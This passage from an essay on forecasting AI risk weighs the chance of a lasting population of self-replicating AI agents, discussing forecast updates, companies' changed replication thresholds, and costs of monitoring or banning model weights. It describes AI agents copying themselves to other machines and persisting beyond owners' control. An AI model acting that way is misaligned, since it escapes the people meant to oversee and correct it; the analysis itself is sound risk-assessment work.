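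People can also treat old evidence as new. In November 2026, METR reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and many people moved their forecasts earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought this was the right direction, but that some people were overreacting and many should have updated months before.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is a good example of updating in public. In January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the original forecast included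 percentiles, readers could see how surprising the result was.

The same forecast shows how a threshold can become uncertain by accident. Its median of 24 hours is above the 16-hour limit of the tasks METR was using in May, so checking it requires a set with longer tasks. If someone chose that set after seeing the results, they could make the forecast look right or wrong.

Forecasters more often change the question deliberately. After Palisade's tests, a sceptic who had said that AI could not copy itself to another machine might insist that only well-defended machines count. A believer who had predicted an agent without an owner might count a criminal botnet that its operators still restart. Either change could produce a reasonable new question, but the forecaster should first record how the old one turned out.

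Writing down planned updates in advance helps with this and lets a forecaster check that they are consistent. The possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting estimate. In the silence example, there is a 16% chance of a report, which would raise the estimate to 75%, and an 84% chance of no report, which would lower it to about 10%. The weighted average is 20%, which matches the starting estimate. A forecaster who expects every plausible result to raise the estimate should raise it now.

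### Replication in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each requires. A company's announcement that a model had reached the threshold for replication would once have been a useful signal, but Air and colleagues describe how two companies have changed this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, reclassified it as a "checkpoint", so reaching it no longer triggered those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly moved replication from its tracked abilities to a research category that does not delay releases.

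These changes are weak evidence that replication is less dangerous than people thought. A company may have decided that other thresholds, such as those for weapons or AI research, cover the worst harms better, which is close to METR's reason for giving replication a lower priority. But the changes do affect what a forecaster can infer when a company releases a model without the stricter safeguards. Under the original Anthropic policy, such a release implied that the company did not think the model had reached the replication threshold, but that inference no longer holds under the versions that Air and colleagues describe.

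### Acting on a 5% chance

A probability doesn't determine what anyone should do. That also depends on how much harm the event would cause, how much of the harm a measure would prevent and what the measure costs. The expected saving is

probability of the event × harm if it happens × share of the harm prevented

and a measure is worth its cost if the saving is larger.

This example uses illustrative figures: a 5% chance of a lasting population of agents by the end of 2030, which is at the low end of the earlier middle estimate, and $10 billion of damage if that happens. Cheap preparation might involve hosting companies watching for unusual automated purchases of servers and agreeing on how to remove copies together. A more expensive measure might be a ban on publishing the weights of capable models, which would also deprive honest users of them.

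| | Cheap preparation | Costly ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Share of the harm prevented | 40% | 80% |
| Expected saving at 5% | $200 million | $400 million |
| Probability at which it breaks even | 1.25% | 62.5% |

Preparation saves four times what it costs. The ban prevents more harm but costs over 12 times what it saves.

The last row also makes precise probabilities less important. The estimates for a lasting population ran from about 0.5% to 37%. Preparation is worthwhile over most of that range, and the ban isn't worthwhile anywhere in it. Two people who put the chance at 3% and 30% can therefore agree to prepare and to reject the ban.

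They might still disagree about the size of the harm. At a 5% chance of $200 billion in harm, the ban alone would save an expected $8 billion, more than its $5 billion cost. But if preparation had already cut the harm by 40%, the ban would save only $4.8 billion, slightly less than it costs. Anyone who argues for a ban should therefore count only what it would save once the cheap measures are in place.

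Preparation has to begin before the warning signs if it takes longer to organise than a population of agents takes to spread. It also depends on people with scarce skills, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reports. Expensive measures can wait for stronger evidence if governments decide in advance what would trigger them. In the $10 billion example, raising the estimate from 5% to the ban's break-even point would take evidence about 32 times more likely with a lasting population than without one. A single confirmed agent that one hosting company could switch off would be much weaker evidence than that.

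### Is a bare possibility enough?

Some people would act even without an estimate, because such an agent is possible and could do serious harm. Qu and colleagues argue for proactive analysis because an agent that has changed its methods and produced many copies may be hard to trace to anyone who is legally responsible. If nobody can pay compensation afterwards, prevention matters more. Poor detection is another reason to start early, since other cases may go unnoticed before the first is confirmed. And if a population of agents proved impossible to remove, a government that had waited could no longer prevent it.

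The mere possibility of an outcome can support opposite policies equally well. A ban on publishing model weights could prevent an unstoppable population of agents, but it could also help one survive by depriving defenders of the models they need to find weaknesses first. Deciding whether to impose a ban therefore requires some judgement about which effect is more likely.

Very large imagined losses cause a similar problem. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 quadrillion is an expected loss of $1 billion. Anyone can invent a thousand such scenarios, and by this reasoning it could be worth spending up to $1 trillion to prepare for them all, however far-fetched they are. Irreversibility is a good reason to count a loss as larger, but we still need to estimate how likely the loss is.

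When the probability is very uncertain, a forecaster can ask whether it is clearly above the break-even point. The claim that a lasting population has more than a 1.25% chance is much easier to defend than any exact figure.

Qu and colleagues mostly propose measures that are closer to preparation than to a ban. They suggest monitoring for agents that buy computing power in unusual patterns, making fully automated activity more expensive, and checking for human users in sensitive settings. They also discuss requiring an agent to carry insurance or post a bond, and letting authorities freeze its funds.

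A measure that costs a government little may still impose large costs on the public. If an extra identity check wasted ten cents' worth of time for each of a billion people, it would cost $100 million. If the check prevented no additional harm, adding this cost to the preparation budget above would raise the break-even probability from 1.25% to 3.75%.
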